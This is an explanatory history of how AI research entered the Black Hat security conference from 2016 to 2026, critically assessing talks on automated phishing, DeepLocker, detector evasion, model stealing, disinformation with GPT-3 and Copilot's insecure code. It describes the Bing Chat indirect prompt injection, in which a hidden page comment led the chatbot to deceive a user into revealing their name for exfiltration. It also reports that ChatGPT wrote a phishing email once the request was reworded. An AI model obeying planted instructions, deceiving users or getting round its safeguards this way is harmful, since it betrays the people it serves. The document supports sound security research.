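# How the Black Hat security conference turned toward AI, 2016–2026

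## What Black Hat is, and its AI talks from 2016 to 2019

Black Hat is a series of computer security conferences, the largest of which takes place in Las Vegas each August. Jeff Moss, who had already started the hacker convention DEF CON, founded it in 1997 to bring hackers' research to corporate and government security staff. It now also has editions in Europe, Asia, Canada and the Middle East. According to its Wikipedia article, *Black Hat (conference)*, CMP Media, a subsidiary of the British company UBM, bought the conference in 2005, and Informa acquired UBM in June 2018. Informa, a British events and publishing group, still owns Black Hat. Its reviewers may see proposals only under a confidentiality agreement to which Informa is a party.

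The Briefings are the main research talks, and a Review Board of outside security experts selects them. Trainings are courses, usually of two or four days, that run before the Briefings begin. The Business Hall is the exhibition floor, where companies show their products. Sponsored sessions are talks in slots that companies pay for, and they do not go through the Briefings selection process. For its 2025 event, Black Hat (2025) announced over 100 Briefings, over 100 Trainings and over 120 sponsored sessions. A Business pass covers the keynotes, the Business Hall and the sponsored sessions, but not the Briefings. A visitor with this pass could hear two days of talks about AI without attending a single Briefing, so a report that "everything at Black Hat" was about one subject may not describe the Briefings.

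### How a talk gets onto the programme

According to Black Hat's *Call for Papers* (2018), its 24-member Review Board checked every proposal for uniqueness, accuracy and expertise, and often asked researchers questions about their claims. Black Hat gave priority to new research, tools and vulnerabilities, and to proposals that came with a white paper (a written account of the work). It disqualified product pitches, allowed the speaker's employer a logo on only two slides, and stated that nobody could buy a Briefing.

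These rules keep out advertising, but vendors' employees can still give talks. In all four cases below, the speakers worked for companies that sell security products or services, and the findings had some bearing on what those companies sold.

Black Hat's 24 reviewers faced more than 600 proposals in one year and needed at least half an hour for each thoughtful one, according to Help Net Security's *How to get your talk accepted at Black Hat*. By August 2026 Black Hat's president, Suzy Pallett, was speaking of thousands of submissions. Her interview in SiliconANGLE's *How peer review keeps Black Hat’s global stage credible* (2026) also describes the board as independent of the organisers, though this is the organiser's own account, given to a paid media partner of the event. For the European conference of December 2026, Black Hat (2026) bans text generated by a large language model (LLM,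 a model, such as those behind ChatGPT, that is trained on very large amounts of text and can write text and code) from any part of a proposal, but lets researchers use one to edit what they wrote themselves.

Researchers submit each proposal under a track, or subject category, and the choice matters because reviewers specialise. One board member wrote in Insinuator's *Some Quick Tips for Submitting a Talk to Black Hat or TROOPERS* (2017) that they reviewed only for specific tracks. Another, in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Blackhat and Human Factors*, takes responsibility for the whole Human Factors track, which covers people's part in security. Each track has a description of what its reviewers want. For the Cryptography track at its 2019 European event, Black Hat warned that a talk would "almost always be backed up with running code". Under the 2026 rules, the board can move a proposal to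 a more suitable track and a researcher can name a second one, but submitting the same research to several tracks risks disqualification.

The legend on the 2016 Black Hat schedule lists tracks such as Malware, Human Factors, Network Defense and Web AppSec, but none for AI yet. Researchers had to submit proposals about neural networks under an older subject, and presumably had to win over specialists in it. None of the papers and abstracts for the four talks below lists the track.

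### Targets and tools

Most Briefings, then and now, are about finding and exploiting flaws in conventional software, hardware and networks. One 2025 talk, for example, was about how a timing flaw in Intel processors lets an attacker read memory that the processor should protect.

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. In the standard example, an image classifier labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a very faint layer of carefully computed noise is added. *Shrinking and Exploring Adversarial Search Spaces* (Evans, 2017) reproduces this example from earlier work by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. The classifier's weakness is in what it learned, not in its code, which makes it different from the flaw in the Intel chip.

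AI is the target in the panda case, but in other talks it is a tool, and it matters whether an attacker or a defender is using it. People often call all three "AI security", though a conference could have many talks on one and almost none on another.

On the Black Hat (2016) schedule for that August, only 3 of 117 Briefings had AI, machine learning or data science in the title, though others may have used the techniques without saying so there. One of the three was about mapping similarities between malware samples with a neural network. In *Applied Machine Learning for Data Exfil and Other Fun Topics*, Wolff covered offensive and defensive uses and promised to release the tools. The third talk got the most attention.

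### AI as the attacker's tool

Spear phishing means sending a deceptive message written for one person. It works better than mass phishing, but somebody has to research each victim. Seymour and Tully (2016) worked at ZeroFox, a security firm in Baltimore. In *Weaponizing data science for social engineering*, they asked whether machine learning could do both the research and the writing, and so combine the reach of mass phishing with the success of spear phishing. Their program, SNAP_R, picked out promising targets on Twitter and used a neural network to write each of them a post, with a link, on a subject they had been tweeting about. Seymour and Tully then measured how many of the targets clicked the link.

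The reported success rate in tests on 90 users was between 30% and 66%, compared with 5–14% in earlier reports on mass phishing and 45% for large-scale spear phishing by hand.

That result is striking but loosely measured. The comparison figures come from other people's studies of other campaigns, and there was no control group receiving handwritten tweets. Seymour and Tully also don't explain why the range is so wide. For 90 people, it runs from 27 successes to about 59. The choice of Twitter also contributed a good deal to the result. An earlier program, Honey-Phish, had sent 41 generated emails to phishers to trick them in turn, and got only 2 responses because its English was noticeably unlike a human's. Twitter users were used to broken English because of the 140-character limit, which was one reason for moving there. LLMs now write fluent prose at any length, so attackers no longer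 need a medium where bad grammar seems normal.

The Register (2016) called the bot "a data-driven menace unleashed at the Black Hat security conference". Seymour and Tully listed tamer uses for it: testing a company's defences from inside, recruiting staff, and getting people to engage on social media.

IBM's DeepLocker, from August 2018, also put AI in the attacker's hands, but used it to hide the malware's intended victim. Malware aimed at one victim normally contains a test for whether it has reached them, and an analyst who finds the test learns who the victim was meant to be. In *DeepLocker*, Kirat and Jang (2018) and their IBM colleague Marc Stoecklin asked whether a neural network could conceal the test. In a demonstration that IBM (2018) described beforehand on its blog, they hid WannaCry, a well-known piece of ransomware (malware that locks up files and demands payment), inside a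 video-conferencing program. The program behaved normally until the camera saw one particular face, and then the network produced the key that unlocked the ransomware. An analyst who took the program apart would find the network, but would find it very hard to work out whose face it responds to.

The abstract, which also appears on IBM Research's *DeepLocker* (2018) page, states that the ransomware "remains undetected by malware analysis tools", but IBM gave no detection rate and described no trial in which outside analysts tried to crack it. A live demonstration is good evidence that somebody can build such malware, but it doesn't show how often the malware would work or whether criminals would bother with it when simpler methods are enough.

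IBM acknowledged that nobody had seen malware of this class in the wild, but wrote that it "would not be surprised" if attackers were already using it, a claim that no observation could disprove. Stoecklin repeated the first point in eWeek's *IBM Demonstrates DeepLocker AI Malware at Black Hat*. In ITPro Today's *Artificial Intelligence Risk*, the analyst Chris Gonsalves of The 2112 Group thought the project worth talking about, with reservations. The AI in DeepLocker only recognised a face and released a key. Attackers can now also use LLMs to write text and code, which DeepLocker's AI did not do.

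### AI as the target

By 2017 several antivirus companies were using machine learning to catch malware. Older products compare a file with hand-written signatures of known malware. A machine-learning detector instead learns statistical patterns from many malicious and harmless files, so it can flag a malicious file that nobody has seen before. It can also make mistakes that an attacker can look for. In *Bot vs. Bot*, Anderson (2017) illustrated this with a file that a model scored at 0.95, meaning malicious. Structural changes that didn't affect the file's behaviour lowered the score to 0.49, just barely benign.

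The talk's white paper, *Evading Machine Learning Malware Detection* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2017), examined how well an attacker could automatically evade a detector while knowing almost nothing about it. Earlier attacks had reached evasion rates of up to 100%, but they required knowledge of the model or a score for every attempt, or they altered only a list of numbers describing the file and never produced a file that ran. Anderson and colleagues assumed an attacker who can submit a file, learns only whether it was labeled malicious or benign, and has to end up with working malware.

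Their attacker was a program trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success. It could make up to twenty harmless-looking changes to each file, and it trained for up to 100,000 rounds against a detector that the team had trained on 100,000 files. The team then tested the attacker on 200 malicious files that it had not trained on.

| Attacker | Share of the 200 files that got past |
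| --- | --- |
| Random changes, no learning | 13% |
| Learned from "malicious" or "benign" only | 16% |
| Learned from the detector's numerical score | 14% |

Anderson and colleagues called the results modest, which is generous if anything. The gap between 16% and 13% is about six files in a sample of 200, and chance alone can easily move the figure by two or three points, so the experiment hardly shows that the learning helped. Random changes did get roughly one malicious file in eight past the detector, but the detector was an easy one. Anderson and colleagues called it a toy model and trained it on the same features their attacker could see, which they expected to make the attack look more effective.

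Anderson and colleagues also uploaded twenty of the altered files to VirusTotal, which scans files with dozens of antivirus products. The median number of products that flagged a file fell from 31 of 63 to 18. This is the more worrying result for users of commercial antivirus software, though twenty files is a very small sample. They recommended adding such files to a detector's training data to close the blind spots the files reveal.

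InfoconDB lists *Bot vs. Bot for Evading Machine Learning Malware Detection* as a 25-minute talk on 27 July 2017. SecurityWeek wrote that week that machine learning was a great aid to security but "not a silver bullet", because if it can learn to detect malware, it can also learn to avoid detection.

### AI as the defender's tool

A year later, Harang and Ducau (2018), two researchers at the antivirus company Sophos, had data relevant to whether real attackers were doing any of this. In *Measuring the speed of the Red Queen’s Race*, they used malware detectors to measure how fast malware changes.

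Harang and Ducau collected 3 million Windows programs a month from January 2017 to April 2018, roughly 70% harmless and 30% malicious, each one new to their source that month. They trained a separate neural network on each month's files, sixteen networks in total, and ran each on the files from every later month. An ordinary classifier trained on cats and dogs will label a whale as one or the other. Their design also reports low confidence when a file looks unlike anything in its training data, so a rising share of low-confidence files is a rough sign that new kinds of files are appearing.

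The share rose by about 1 percentage point a quarter, while the share of files that the networks recognised with high confidence fell by about 4 points a quarter. Harang and Ducau concluded that a detector becomes outdated mostly because familiar malware disappears, and much less because attackers invent something new.

WannaCry, which spread around the world in May 2017, is a good test because it was absent from the January files used to train the network. The network still made high-confidence predictions for 55.9% of WannaCry samples and detected over 99.9% of those, presumably because WannaCry resembled older ransomware. It made high-confidence predictions for only 2.75% of samples from another family, HWorld, so the WannaCry result does not hold for every family.

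Because the drift was slow and most malware families changed little from month to month, Harang and Ducau inferred that techniques for evading machine-learning detectors did not appear to be widespread. They were right to be cautious, since a malicious file altered well enough to pass for a harmless one might not register as novel to these networks. The method is therefore better at ruling out widespread, clumsy evasion than rare, skilful evasion. Still, 48 million files are far broader evidence than any other talk in this group offers, and they suggest that Anderson's attack was more advanced than most criminals needed in 2018.

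InfoconDB lists *Measuring the Speed of the Red Queen's Race* as a 25-minute talk on 8 August 2018. The DeepLocker talk had an hour the next day.

The targets have since changed. Harang, now at the chip company NVIDIA, returned to Black Hat in 2024 with a talk on LLM security and in 2025 with one on AI agents. Agents are LLMs connected to tools so they can take actions as well as answer questions.

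### Hype, as people saw it then

Complaints about AI marketing predate all of these talks. In *USA 2015* (2015), Black Hat's organisers introduced three machine-learning Briefings by remarking that many vendors were touting the technology as the ultimate malware defence and that its "eager proponents aren't telling the full story". One of the three was titled *Defeating Machine Learning: What Your Security Vendor is Not Telling You*.

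Black Hat's own publicity was slow to mention AI. In July 2016, Black Hat (2016) announced the full schedule with a list of ten key areas, from mobile hacking to web applications, that did not include AI. The event did have a sponsored workshop called *Breaking the Machine Learning Hype Cycle*, so the hype was already familiar enough for a sponsor to use opposition to it as marketing. In May 2017, Black Hat (2017) put machine learning in the headline of a press release, alongside smart grids and mobile phones, and introduced the talks on it as "exploring the hype".

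SCHTASK, who attended in 2018 and wrote up the week for a hardware forum, joked that a nickel for every mention of "Deep Learning / AI driven security" over the past two years would have added up to a fortune. In the same post, SCHTASK named DeepLocker as the Briefing that made the strongest impression. This is one person's view, but the two remarks are consistent, since the complaint was about products and DeepLocker was research.

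Black Hat had only a handful of AI talks that August, but DEF CON offered more a few days later. AI Village (2018), a group with its own programme at DEF CON, listed 25 talks, workshops and exhibits on AI, and put Anderson and Harang on the same panel about malware. Black Hat first opened a track for AI, machine learning and data science in its February 2020 call for papers, announced in AIwire's *Black Hat USA Launches 2020 Call for Papers and Registration* (2020).

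## The AI track created in 2020, and its first three years

Black Hat opened its 2020 call for papers on 4 February with a revised list of tracks, including two new ones, "Defense" and "AI, ML & Data Science". According to the press release, which AIwire carried, Black Hat also renamed some older tracks and widened their subjects. Cyber-Physical Systems, for example, now covered self-driving vehicles, drones, industrial control systems and avionics. Black Hat said the changes were meant to "better reflect the major trends and technologies impacting information security". It gave no separate reason for adding the AI track, and the sample topics in the release were familiar ones, such as network security, malware, mobile devices and cryptography.

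Black Hat created the AI track in 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so the track was not a response to it. A new track was not unusual, since Black Hat (2017) had announced one for Applied Security three years before the AI track. The AI track mattered mostly to AI researchers, who no longer had to submit under an older subject.

The track is a poor measure of how much AI there was at the conference. Black Hat (2024) said the track "includes research beyond solely AI", as the words "data science" in its name suggest. The track also leaves out some AI talks. Board member Nathan Hamiel explained in *Black Hat AI Track Submissions* (2023) that a talk about one piece of malware that happens to use machine learning belongs under Malware.

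### More submissions than any other track

Justine Bone, chief executive of the medical security company MedSec, reviewed proposals for the new track in its first year, as well as for Policy and Community. In a June 2020 interview published by Black Hat, *Fast Chat with Justine Bone*, Bone said the AI track had received more submissions than any other. Bone gave no figures and the interview was publicity for the event, but Bone was in a position to know as a reviewer.

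Only seven of the talks given in 2020, though, named AI, machine learning, deep learning or neural networks in the title. InfoconDB's *Black Hat USA 2020* lists about 90 talks besides the keynotes and closing discussions, so that is about 8%, up from under 3% by a similar count in 2016. Black Hat (2020) announced the Briefings in May under a headline about mobile research, election security and healthcare. The conference took place online that year, during a pandemic and ahead of a US presidential election.

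Bone thought AI could do a great deal for both attack and defence, and pointed out that many security products already depended on it heavily. But the risks were only starting to become clear, and the field's different kinds of experts first needed a common vocabulary. Speakers that August used "extraction", "stealing" and "leakage" for the copying of somebody else's model, which supports Bone's point about vocabulary.

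Bone also wanted new material without losing the conference's character. Many reviewers "come from offensive roots", meaning they had started out by breaking into systems. But the industry had matured and needed more than new "ways to hack" things, so Bone looked for proposals that described an attack and also suggested a solution.

### Attacks on working AI systems

In *Practical Defenses Against Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Ariel Herbert-Voss of OpenAI, a co-founder of DEF CON's AI Village, complained that hype had reduced the debate to "gradient-based comparisons of blueberry muffins and chihuahuas". The muffins and chihuahuas are a stock example of easily confused pictures. Gradient-based attacks use a model's internals to calculate which small changes to an image will most alter the model's answer, as when a classifier takes a panda for a gibbon. Herbert-Voss objected that such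 examples didn't reflect what attackers actually do, and that the advice on defence didn't match real threats either. The talk instead covered attacks on recommendation engines, trading systems, email filters, face recognition and malware detectors.

According to a write-up of the talk on the security company Veracode's blog, Herbert-Voss divided the attacks into two groups. In the first, the attacker feeds the system bad inputs, such as stickers on a road that confuse a Tesla's autopilot, Twitter bots whose messages influence a cryptocurrency trading system, or click farms that push up a product's ratings. None of these requires gradient calculations. In the second group, the attacker learns how a model behaves to plan an attack on it. One team published fake Android apps, recorded how real people used them, and trained a model to imitate those people so that its fake activity would get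 past fraud detection.

The recommended defences were simple. The trading company switched to a list of approved sources. A second camera cut false positives in face recognition by about 75%, and rounding a model's numerical outputs made it 60% harder to reverse-engineer. Herbert-Voss put the overall reduction in attacks at about 85%. The advice is sensible even without these figures, which are hard to use because Veracode's summary doesn't explain what Herbert-Voss counted as an attack or over what period. That July, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) similarly complained in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that academics had studied adversarial examples thoroughly but had proposed only "a few promising defenses".

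*CloudLeak* (Jin, Yu and Ho, 2020), on the same day, was about the second kind of attack. Companies such as Microsoft and Google sell access to image classifiers over the internet. A customer pays a small fee to submit a picture and gets back a label with a confidence score, but never sees the model. *CloudLeak* showed how a customer could build a copy of the model from these answers alone.

The attacker starts with a large public image-recognition network, which can already recognize general features of pictures and so needs training only for the particular task. The attacker then chooses which pictures to send. Pictures near the border between two categories are more useful than easily classified ones because they help show where that border lies. Jin and colleagues therefore used adversarial machine learning to alter ordinary pictures until they were near a border. They sent these to the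 paid service, collected the labels, and retrained the last layers of the public network on the results.

A copy of a Microsoft service that recognised traffic signs was only 16% accurate after 430 queries, but reached 76% after 2,150 queries, which cost $2.15. A copy of a flower classifier reached 88% after 2,550 queries, which cost $7.65. Most earlier attacks had needed between 66,000 and 111,000 queries, though one had needed only about 7,000. For the same money, what appears to be plain random sampling reached 70% on the traffic signs and 79% on the flowers, so choosing the pictures cleverly seems to have added only 6 and 9 percentage points.

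Jin and colleagues concluded that stealing models is "possible and cheap", and the prices support them. Their claim that the attack could "easily bypass" PRADA, a program that checks a customer's queries for signs of copying, is weaker. The attack did get past PRADA at lenient settings, but at the strictest setting for the traffic-sign model, PRADA detected every version of it after 110 queries, long before the attacker would have had even the 16% copy. This doesn't settle the matter, because a strict setting presumably also flags more honest customers, and an attacker could spread the queries over several accounts. But the slides treat defences mainly as something to evade, which is not quite what Bone had asked for.

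The *CloudLeak* abstract names services from Microsoft, Face++, IBM, Google and Clarifai as targets. Model theft came up again that December at Black Hat Europe, where *Hermes Attack* (2020) covered the case of a company that runs a licensed model on its own machines and wants to stop paying the license fee.

### Generative AI before ChatGPT

Generative AI produces new text, images or sound, whereas the classifiers above only sort their input. It was already on the programme in 2020, with *Repurposing Neural Networks to Generate Synthetic Media for Information Operations* and *How I Created My Clone Using AI*. InfoconDB's *Black Hat USA 2021* lists a talk on the LLM GPT-3 and another on using commercial AI services for targeted phishing, which was also the purpose of Seymour and Tully's 2016 Twitter bot.

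OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, but only to selected users. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre. Their team had six months of access, according to the abstract of *Disinformation At Scale* (2021). They wanted to know how useful the model would be to someone spreading lies for political ends.

In *Disinformation at Scale*, Lohn and Musser (2021) presented text their team had generated with GPT-3. Given a few of the cryptic posts behind the QAnon conspiracy theory, GPT-3 produced another in the same style. It turned an Associated Press report on the storming of the US Capitol into a piece headed "President Trump is Rightfully Disappointed". It also wrote short arguments for and against withdrawing from Afghanistan and imposing sanctions on China. For comparison, Lohn and Musser showed a story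 by the older GPT-2 that began with an AI becoming sentient during a presentation at Black Hat but within a few lines had changed subject to a bot that shoots people.

The GPT-3 examples were "selected results", so they are closer to the model's best work than to its average. CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, the study behind the talk, tested GPT-3 on six common disinformation tasks. The researchers found that it did much better when a skilled person wrote the prompts and edited the output, and they did not expect it to replace all the humans in a disinformation campaign.

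The cost estimates are stronger evidence. Lohn and Musser assumed that hardware could be rented for about $50 an hour. GPT-3 would then take an hour and three-quarters to write 90,000 words, roughly the length of a novel, at a cost of $87.50. A short post would cost about two cents. Writing 1% of 850 million posts a day, apparently Twitter's volume, would require 150 copies of the model and $65 million a year, which a government could afford. But it would also require around 350,000 accounts, each posting 24 times a day.

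Lohn and Musser saw "very little hope" of recognising the bots by their writing, so they recommended looking for accounts and networks that post too much. They also predicted that anyone would soon be able to generate thousands of GPT-3 messages cheaply, which ChatGPT made possible fifteen months later.

By 2022 generative AI had also reached programmers. In June 2021 GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, released a preview of Copilot, which suggests the next lines as a programmer types. It used a version of GPT-3 with further training on public code. Much of that code has security flaws, and a model that predicts the most likely continuation may well reproduce them. *In Need of 'Pair' Review*, which InfoconDB lists as a 40-minute talk on 10 August 2022, examined how often this happens.

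For *In Need of 'Pair' Review* (2022), Pearce, Tan and colleagues wrote 89 short, unfinished programs, each of which a careless programmer could complete in a way that introduced a particular weakness. They asked GitHub Copilot for up to 25 completions of each, discarded those that would not run, and checked the remaining 1,689 for that weakness, either by hand or with CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner.

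| Part of the study | Unfinished programs | First suggestion vulnerable | Usable completions | Vulnerable completions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common software weaknesses, in C and Python | 54 | 24 | 1,084 | 477 (44%) |
| One database task, worded 17 ways | 17 | 4 | 407 | 152 (37%) |
| Hardware designs, in the language Verilog | 18 | 7 | 198 | 56 (28%) |
| All | 89 | 35 | 1,689 | 685 (41%) |

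Code in C was vulnerable more often than code in Python, at 50% against 38%. In one C program, Copilot's first suggestion set aside 32 characters for numbers that could run to 47, so the program could overwrite neighbouring memory. Copilot also suggested MD5, an outdated way of protecting passwords, presumably because much old code still uses it. Copilot did better with permissions and basic web tasks such as logging in.

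The middle row covers a task in which a careless completion would let an attacker slip commands into a database (SQL injection). According to the journal version, *Asleep at the Keyboard*, 6 of 25 completions of the original program were vulnerable. With an added comment asking for the code to be written "in a secure manner", 10 of 25 were vulnerable, though with samples this small the increase could be chance. The surrounding code made a difference too large for chance. None of 18 completions was vulnerable when the file already had a safe database function, compared with 17 of 18 when it had an unsafe one. A company with insecure code could therefore expect Copilot to suggest more insecure code.

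Pearce and colleagues chose situations that invited mistakes, and real projects give Copilot much more code to work from, so the 41% doesn't measure how much of its everyday output was insecure. They also didn't set human programmers the same tasks, so the study can't show whether Copilot was worse than the people using it. But they checked each completion for only one weakness, and some of those they passed may have had others.

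In this study, Copilot wrote flawed code without any attacker's involvement. The flaws were of the kinds that Black Hat's audience had been finding in human code for decades, and Pearce and colleagues advised programmers to keep checking Copilot's work. They ran the original tests in August 2021 (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, *Asleep at the Keyboard*, 2021), so the results were a year old when they presented them in Las Vegas. The models they tested have long been superseded, and the study's percentages don't apply to current coding assistants.

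## 2023 and 2024: the first conferences after ChatGPT

Black Hat USA 2023 opened with a keynote about AI, eight months after ChatGPT came out. A month before the conference, its general manager, Steve Wylie, had said in ITSPmagazine's *AI, Cyber Warfare, and Beyond* (2023) that the organisers set no theme in advance and wait to see "what sort of bubbles up" from the community. That is a fair description of the Briefings, of which there were 98 that year (Black Hat, 2023), but less so of the opening keynote. Wylie said in the same interview that AI was a big trend and that the organisers wanted a keynote that dug into it. They chose Maria Markstedter, a member of the Review Board. The other keynotes that August were about Ukraine's cyber defences and US national cybersecurity strategy.

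### Markstedter's keynote and DARPA's competition

Markstedter founded Azeria Labs and runs a popular blog on reverse-engineering Arm software. According to SC Media's *Black Hat USA keynote*, she compared AI language models to "troubled teenagers" who need supervision, and the AI industry to the first iPhone. That phone had critical bugs and ran every program with full privileges, but businesses adopted it, and its security improved later. She expected AI to follow the same pattern.

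Markstedter's main concern was AI agents, which were still experimental in August 2023. A company would want an agent to read its private data and the public internet, and to act in its business applications without asking each time. Security teams normally decide which employee may open which system, and she argued that they would have to rethink this for a program whose actions nobody can fully predict. She also asked the audience to build tools for examining AI models, like those reverse engineers use on ordinary programs. Attacks on agents have since become a regular subject at Black Hat.

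During the same opening session, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition to build systems that find and fix software flaws automatically. It offered almost $20 million in prizes, plus $7 million to help small businesses compete, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America's Critical Software* (2023). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to supply their technology. DARPA (2023) scheduled the semifinal and final for DEF CON, so Black Hat mainly hosted the announcement. Team Atlanta won in August 2025, when the finalists' systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

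### Instructions hidden in a web page

The Briefing *Compromising LLMs* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) covered prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an LLM reads so that the model acts for the attacker. The blogger and programmer Simon Willison (2023) called it "the big Black Hat 2023 Prompt Injection talk".

The accompanying paper, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), demonstrates how an attacker who owns a web page could use Bing Chat to get a visitor's real name. Bing Chat, in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, read the open page to help answer the visitor's questions. A comment in the page's code, invisible to the visitor, told the chatbot to find out the name without raising suspicion. One of the researchers played the visitor and asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the visitor's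 plans, job and pen name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to a "secret online community" with the name scrambled into the address. Clicking the link would have sent the name to the attacker.

This works because an LLM receives the user's question and the page's contents as the same kind of text and cannot reliably distinguish instructions from material it is only meant to read. Microsoft's filters ended a Bing Chat session when a user typed certain forbidden instructions, but allowed the same instructions from a web page. Until then, prompt injection had mostly meant users typing tricks into their own chatbot, so Greshake and colleagues called their version "indirect". Unlike the altered panda photograph, the indirect attack requires no calculation and hardly any knowledge of the model.

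In a mock email program, the team also got an LLM to forward a malicious message to everyone in the address book, as a computer worm would. Hidden comments could also influence GitHub Copilot's suggestions, but their effect was much weaker inside a larger program.

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks but gave no success rates. That matters less for a vulnerability talk than for the phishing research below, because one working attack on a live product proves that the product has a problem. The researchers informed OpenAI, Microsoft and Germany's federal cybersecurity office. On their last slide they wrote, "There is no mitigation, and there can be no mitigation." The first half was a reasonable summary of 2023, but a few successful attacks can't establish the second, which is about every possible defence.

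### A phishing experiment with 112 people

In *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023) returned to Seymour and Tully's 2016 question of whether a machine can write a deceptive message that people click on, this time with a control group. They recruited 112 people, mostly Harvard students, through flyers and university mailing lists, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They then randomly divided the participants into four groups and sent each group a different email offering a Starbucks gift card.

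The control group got an existing phishing email from the internet. The second group got an email written by GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. For the third group, the team wrote an email by hand using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a message look credible, relevant to the recipient and normal in how it works. For the fourth, they generated an email with GPT-4 and edited it to fit the V-Triad.

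| Email | Clicked, all participants | Clicked, inactive participants removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing phishing email (control) | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% |
| V-Triad, by hand | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-4 and V-Triad | 43% | 81% |

There are two columns because only 77 of the 112 participants replied to the follow-up email and claimed their reward. Some of the others may never have checked their inbox, so Heiding and colleagues recalculated the rates after excluding anyone who had neither clicked nor replied. The true rates are probably between those in the two columns.

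With about 28 people in each group, GPT-4's lead over the control email is about three clicks, which could easily be chance. The handwritten email's lead over GPT-4's is much larger and less likely to be chance. But each method had only one email, and the handwritten one mentioned Harvard and had a logo, while GPT-4's did not mention Harvard. A slightly different prompt got GPT-4 to mention Harvard in the fourth group's email. The results are therefore better evidence about these four emails than about the methods used to write them. The range for the combined email, from 43% to 81%, is too wide to show whether GPT-4 helped or hurt.

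The stronger argument is that GPT-4 saves attackers time. In a longer version of *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023) estimated that writing V-Triad emails for 112 people would take 590 minutes by hand, but 127 minutes with GPT-4's help. If an attacker's time is worth $100 an hour, each successful attack must bring in $13.30 to break even when the emails are written by hand, but only $4.40 with GPT-4. A somewhat worse email written with GPT-4 can therefore still be profitable.

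ChatGPT refused to write a "phishing email" but wrote one when the team asked for an "informative email". A gift-card offer is ordinary marketing unless it contains a malicious link, so a filter on the text alone probably could not have stopped this.

The team also tried LLMs as a defence, with four emails of each kind. Anthropic's Claude recognised one of the four GPT-4 emails as malicious when asked what the email was for, but flagged all four when asked whether the email was suspicious. The second question isn't reliable with every model, because Google's Bard often raised its estimate by 10 to 20 points each time the team repeated the question, even for harmless emails.

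By December 2024, a follow-up, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), had turned to automating whole campaigns. It also reported that a newer Claude model caught sophisticated phishing attempts and rarely flagged legitimate email.

### How the press described August 2023

*AI and Cybersecurity Take Center Stage at Largest-Ever Black Hat USA* (Gately, 2023) appeared the day before the Briefings began. *Generative AI takes center stage at Black Hat USA 2023* (TechTarget, 2023), published once they were under way, called generative AI the theme, "led by product announcements and keynotes", and noted how visible it was on the show floor. Tenable, for example, launched its ExposureAI product that week, but neither the launch nor the press coverage is evidence about the Briefings.

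Reporters and analysts who did attend talks came away with different impressions. Forrester's *Black Hat USA 2023* (2023) found that many sessions focused heavily on AI, and four of its analysts' five favourite sessions were about it, including Heiding's. Infosecurity Magazine's *Black Hat USA Unwrapped 2023* (2023) described AI as "front and center of conversations", but only two of the magazine's five highlights were mainly about AI. The others included stolen identities and flaws in police radios. The magazine's reporters noticed that almost every AI talk they attended ended with the opportunities for defenders.

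In its 2023 *Report from Black Hat*, subtitled "Many questions, few answers", SiliconANGLE wrote that criminals were probably using ChatGPT but that there was little evidence of it so far. Harang and Ducau had similarly found little evidence of attacks on machine-learning detectors in 2018. Meanwhile, SC Media was already writing about "AI-topic fatigue".

### Hamiel's statement of October 2023

Nathan Hamiel, a researcher at Kudelski Security, leads the AI track for Black Hat's Review Board, according to SC Media's *AI Attacks and LLM Security Matters* (2023). On 4 October 2023 he published his observations on that year's proposals. In earlier years, many proposals had come from practitioners with some academic background. In 2023, the hype around LLMs brought an influx of submitters, including people new to Black Hat and people new to AI. Hamiel welcomed them, but thought many of their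 proposals had the same few faults.

One was that LLMs were "shoehorned into every use case", including problems that nobody found interesting and problems that already had good solutions. Hamiel saw this as a natural stage with any new technology, since people try it on everything to see what works, but he didn't think every experiment deserved a conference talk.

Hamiel was less forgiving about missing measures of success. In far too many proposals, researchers said only that they had used an LLM for some task, not whether it worked, how well, or whether it was better than the traditional way. He was "a bit shocked" that so many left this out, and suspected that some had never checked. He thought a failed experiment could still make a good talk if others could learn from it. Heiding and colleagues had answered all three questions, though with small groups, and found that GPT-4 did not beat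 the traditional way.

Other proposals repeatedly used the word "AI" without naming a method, or were overviews of subjects that other conferences had already covered at length. Some left out so much detail that nobody could have reproduced the work. Hamiel advised researchers who had to keep their methods secret to reconsider submitting, because their proposals would look like sales pitches.

Hamiel had also spent much of the August conference asking attendees, many of them new to the subject, what they wanted from the AI track. They overwhelmingly wanted something they could use, which could be a software tool, an approach to adapt, or a warning of something to prepare for. His example of an unsuitable talk was one that left its audience to read the paper, do months of research and publish slightly better results. He also said that academics had spent a great deal of time on attacks against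 image classifiers, while industry mostly hadn't cared because the attacks didn't affect it. Herbert-Voss had made nearly the same complaint on stage at Black Hat three years earlier.

Hamiel gave no numbers for the proposals or for the attendees he spoke to. But rejected proposals are confidential, so outsiders have little other evidence, and a track lead has no obvious reason to make his own track's submissions sound worse than they were.

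### What belongs in the AI track

Many of the proposals were also submitted to the wrong track. Hamiel requires AI, machine learning or data science to be the main subject of the talk, not just something the researcher used.

A talk about one piece of malware belongs under Malware or Reverse Engineering, no matter how clever the machine learning behind it, because the audience will come to hear about the malware. A talk showing how AI tools can help people take programs apart belongs in the AI track, even if it uses the same malware as its demonstration, because the audience would learn the method.

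Some work could fit either track. Harang and Ducau's 2018 talk was about both malware and the neural networks that detect it. Under Hamiel's rule, its track would depend on which one the proposal put first.

### Later changes to the tracks and rules

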